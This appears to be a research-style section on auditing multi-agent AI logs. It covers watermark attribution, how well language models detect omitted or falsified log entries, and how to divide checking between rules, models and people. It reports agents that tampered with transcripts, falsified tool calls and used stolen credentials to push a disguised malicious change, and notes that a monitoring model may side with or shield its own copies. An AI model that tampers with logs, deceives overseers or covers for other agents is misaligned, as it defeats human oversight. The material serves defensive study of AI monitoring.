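If the logs are gone but the agents' final text survives, an auditor may still be able to work out which agent wrote each part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key that slightly changes how its model chooses words. An auditor with a register of the keys can then look for each agent's statistical pattern in the text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. Two language models given only the text and the number of agents did much worse. With four agents, they were right about 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing if each agent had written an equal share.

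The method works only if the agents used their keys when they wrote the text. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern the keys leave, and the researchers did not test the method against agents that try to remove or forge a pattern. The method can recover the order of the agents' passages in the text, but the agents may have communicated in a different order. If an agent sent a message that left no words in the final text, the method can't detect it.

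## Can a language model do the comparison?

Fixed rules are poor at matching a message with a paraphrase of it, and they can't explain why an entry is missing. An investigator could give the whole comparison to a language model, which can read both versions, but the comparison involves three tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at the others. The tasks are noticing a gap while reading a single log, linking entries that describe the same interaction in different words, and interpreting mismatches.

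### Noticing a gap in a single log

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice that a log is wrong when they have nothing to compare it with. They took 115 logs from programming agents and altered one unit in a copy of each, as in the ledger tests. Three models read the originals and the copies, one log per session, without knowing whether the log had been altered. Each log came with the output of the failing test the agent had to fix and a list of the agent's code changes. Twenty people also judged the logs, with three people per log, and nobody saw both versions of the same log.

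To make their changes hard to detect, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 both versions side by side before the test and asked which one had been altered. At first it was right 84% of the time, because the script that made the changes had left clues, such as token counts that still included deleted messages. After five rounds of repairs it was right 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. A careless deletion might be easier to notice than the ones in this table.

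| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered | Logs with an omission called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini found the most altered logs, but it also flagged two in five clean logs as altered. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the logs with a missing entry and 20% of the clean ones, so its verdict was almost useless for detecting omissions. Claude did better but missed three in five omissions. If one log in twenty were altered, about a third of Claude's warnings would be right, compared with about a tenth of Gemini's.

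Some of Gemini's false alarms came from how the researchers prepared the logs. SWE-agent's logs repeat the whole conversation at every step, so the researchers replaced the repeats with placeholders. Gemini flagged 18 of the 20 clean SWE-agent logs as altered. An investigator who shortens logs to fit a model's input limit could cause the same problem.

### Replies that the harness never wrote down

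If a harness never writes an entry, the surrounding entries may lack the traces that deleting it from a finished log might leave. Dai and colleagues tested this with the altered versions of aider described earlier, which left out a reply or added a false sentence as they wrote the log. They asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether each log was a faithful account of the run. One of Claude's answers was unreadable, so its results cover only 13 honest logs.

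| Logs | Called unfaithful by Claude | Called unfaithful by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| A reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| A false sentence added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Claude called half of the incomplete logs unfaithful, but it also called 38% of the honest logs unfaithful. The 12-point difference amounts to fewer than two logs, and its 95% interval runs from about −23 to +43 points. DeepSeek called honest logs unfaithful more often than incomplete ones. Tossing a coin for each log could easily produce Claude's results. The samples show no sign that either model can detect omissions, though they are too small to rule out a modest ability. We would expect this from Zhao's proof, because a log with an untraceable omission is identical to an honest log of a shorter run.

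The added sentence said that the agent had rerun the tests and that they had all passed, but the log contained no output from a rerun. Claude flagged it every time. DeepSeek flagged 11 of these logs, but it had also flagged 11 honest ones. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked only to describe what happened in the run, Claude quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

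### Reading a log together with an outside record

Dai and colleagues also gave the models the outside ledger, but for a different task. The models had to name the bug the agent was trying to fix and quote the passages they relied on. A program then identified the source of each passage and counted the passage as corroborated if it came from a source other than the agent, such as a tool's output.

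Adding the ledger to the log made little difference. Claude named the fault in 91% of runs with the log alone and 89% with both, Gemini in 74% and 72%, and DeepSeek in 81% and 80%. The corroborated share of Claude's evidence rose by about five percentage points, while the other two models' shares fell by less than two. Only 16% of the passages Claude quoted came from the ledger, compared with 8% for Gemini and 7% for DeepSeek, and most of those passages repeated the agent's own words.

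The researchers used fixed rules to find alterations by comparing the log with the ledger, and never asked models to do this. These results therefore don't show that models are bad at it. Giving a model both records and asking it to list the differences would be a different task from the one tested, and perhaps an easier one.

One result suggests that adding the ledger could make Claude's reports less accurate. In two runs of the experiment where the harness reported failed tests as passed, the agent's repair had failed. Claude correctly reported both failures when it had only the log, but reported both repairs as successful when it also had the ledger. The ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false test result, so Claude may have taken the repetition as confirmation. Two runs are too few to show how often this would happen.

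### Linking entries written in different words

Models are probably most useful for linking. Wang and colleagues warn that logs with the same structure can differ in meaning. For example, one harness might mark a task "complete" when it hands the task over, and another when the result comes back. A rule that compares the two fields would pair the wrong entries, but a model could detect the difference from the surrounding text.

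The best practical evidence comes from the investigation of the July incident, in which analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol traced 93 of the 100 sampled messages to their tool calls. The messages' distinctive wording helped. A proposed link of this kind is also easy to check, because the tool call has to contain the message or the code that produced it. Missing a link, as happened in the first round of tracing, may therefore be a more common mistake for the agents than proposing a false one.

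Wijk and colleagues used looser matching for their collection of important messages. Sol explained each message from its context, and the investigators then joined what one agent wrote to what another read. Failed joins produced the duplicates in that collection. The investigators don't report how many messages they joined to the wrong counterpart.

When the goal is to find omissions, a wrong link does more harm than a missed one, because it hides a real omission and leaves nobody a reason to look. A missed link produces a false alarm, which somebody can check. In the lamp example, the planner's log lacks supplier B's quote. A model that must find a partner for that quote might choose supplier A's quote, which has the same sender and receiver and arrived 40 seconds earlier. It is safer to give the model only the entries that have no partner yet, and to let it answer that no partner exists.

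Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose fixed rules leave 1,000 entries unmatched, of which 900 have a paraphrased partner and 100 have none. A model finds the right partner for 855 of the 900 and leaves the other 45 unmatched. It also wrongly reports a partner for 20 of the 100. Its accuracy is 93.5% (935 of 1,000), but it misses a fifth of the omissions.

### Judging what a mismatch means

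The analysis agents were much less reliable when they had to interpret what they found. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An investigator who relied on agents like these to compare logs could miss real gaps and spend time looking into gaps that don't exist.

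Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. These agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at once. They produced well over a thousand pages, so the investigators checked the most important claims by hand but had to take much of the output on trust.

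Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first account might have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change. An analyst with this tendency could too readily explain a suspicious gap in a log as an accident.

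The results of a search also depended heavily on its instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria had put the share at around 50%. A general search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search for tampering found them, but it missed several known cases, including one by the agent that started the message board. Searches also returned false positives. Of the ten cases found by a search for agents that had considered warning a human, only three to six were real.

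### A model that investigates its own copies

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues worried that a model that had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted might also mislead investigators. Reading the transcripts might make it more likely to do so. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage in this case.

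A model from another company would avoid this conflict of interest, though an organisation may not want to send confidential logs to a competitor. Such a model wouldn't necessarily read the logs less accurately. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek named the fault in 69% of its own runs and 81% of Claude's. Claude was slightly more accurate on its own runs (91%) than on DeepSeek's (83%) or GPT-5.5's (88%). The task gave the models no reason to lie, so these figures don't show whether a model would lie to protect its own copies.

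### Whether a second model would catch the mistakes

Asking two models helps only if they make different mistakes. Dai and colleagues provide a small test of this. They gave 100 quoted passages to Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 to check the program that identified who wrote each one. Haiku agreed with the program on 72 passages and DeepSeek on 68, but the two models agreed with each other on 90.

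These three numbers show how often both models disagreed with the program. Let a be the number of passages on which both agreed with it. Then:

- exactly one model agreed with the program on (72 − a) + (68 − a) = 140 − 2a passages
- the models disagreed with each other on all of those, so 140 − 2a can't exceed 10, and a is at least 65
- both models disagreed with the program on 100 − a − (140 − 2a) = a − 40 passages, which is at least 25

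If the two models had disagreed with the program independently of each other, both would have disagreed with it on about 9 passages (28% × 32%). The actual number was nearly three times as high, although the models came from different companies.

The program could have been wrong about some of these passages. People who labelled the same 100 agreed with it on 82. Even if the people were right about the other 18, that leaves at least 7 passages that both models got wrong. This result covers only one task and one pair of models, but it suggests that agreement between two models can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

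Adding a third model may not solve this, because a vote won't remove leniency if the models share it. The researchers used three models from three companies to mark answers about the fault in the code, and took the majority verdict. In a sample of 100 answers, the majority marked 58 as correct, while three people marked only 44 as correct.

### Dividing the work between rules, models and people

A sensible arrangement gives each job to whatever does it most reliably:

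1. A program pairs the entries that share an identifier or the same text, with one partner for each.
2. A model receives the remaining entries and proposes a partner for each, or none, and quotes the words in both entries that support the link.
3. A program checks that the quotations are real, that neither entry already has a partner, and that names, amounts and the order of events don't conflict.
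4. People check a random sample of the accepted links and another of the entries with no partner. They also examine every mismatch that could lead to an accusation.

The next table shows how far the two studies support each part. Neither tested all four together.

| Part | What the studies found | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The ledger checks of Dai and colleagues found nearly all planted changes, with few false alarms | Groups of agents |
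| Links proposed by a model | The agents used by Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 messages to a tool call | Error rates for paraphrased entries and entries with no partner |
| Checks on quotations | 4%, 7% and 15% of the three models' quotations were not in the material | Whether the check improves the links |
| Human samples | People agreed with the labelling program on 82 of 100 passages | How accurately people judge proposed links |

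Checking quotations by program takes little compute and catches errors, but a genuine quotation may not support the claim attached to it. In the fault-naming test, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek described 87%, 96% and 94% of their evidence as corroborated, while the program's check put the shares at 69%, 41% and 48%, so an investigator should not let a model grade its own evidence.

People make mistakes too. When five people labelled the same ten passages, they all agreed on only two. The human readers also found barely a third of the altered logs. They would probably do better if they saw the two proposed partners side by side instead of a whole log, because they would have something specific to compare.

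An organisation could measure a model's linking errors without human labelling. It could hide the identifiers from pairs of entries that share one, then ask the model to match the entries. It should also remove one entry from some pairs, so that the right answer is sometimes "none". Wijk and colleagues tested their reconstructed times in a similar way. Entries with identifiers may be easier to link than entries without, so the real error rate could be higher than the measured one.

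Models can also write the rules. In the same investigation, an analysis agent wrote the program that extracted clock times from the transcripts, and the investigators checked a sample of its output. A program treats identical entries the same way every time, so one correction can fix a whole class of errors. But someone still has to check what the program does. AI agents wrote most of the patterns that sorted the board's messages into categories, and the investigators were not fully confident that the details matched their design.

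Using models only for the remaining cases also saves money. The investigators estimate that in six days they used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. An organisation that compares logs every day could not spend at that rate for long.

When the logs are large, people need to check a large sample of the accepted links. If they check 100 at random and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 4%. Among 10,000 accepted links, up to about 370 could then be wrong, and each of those could hide an omission.
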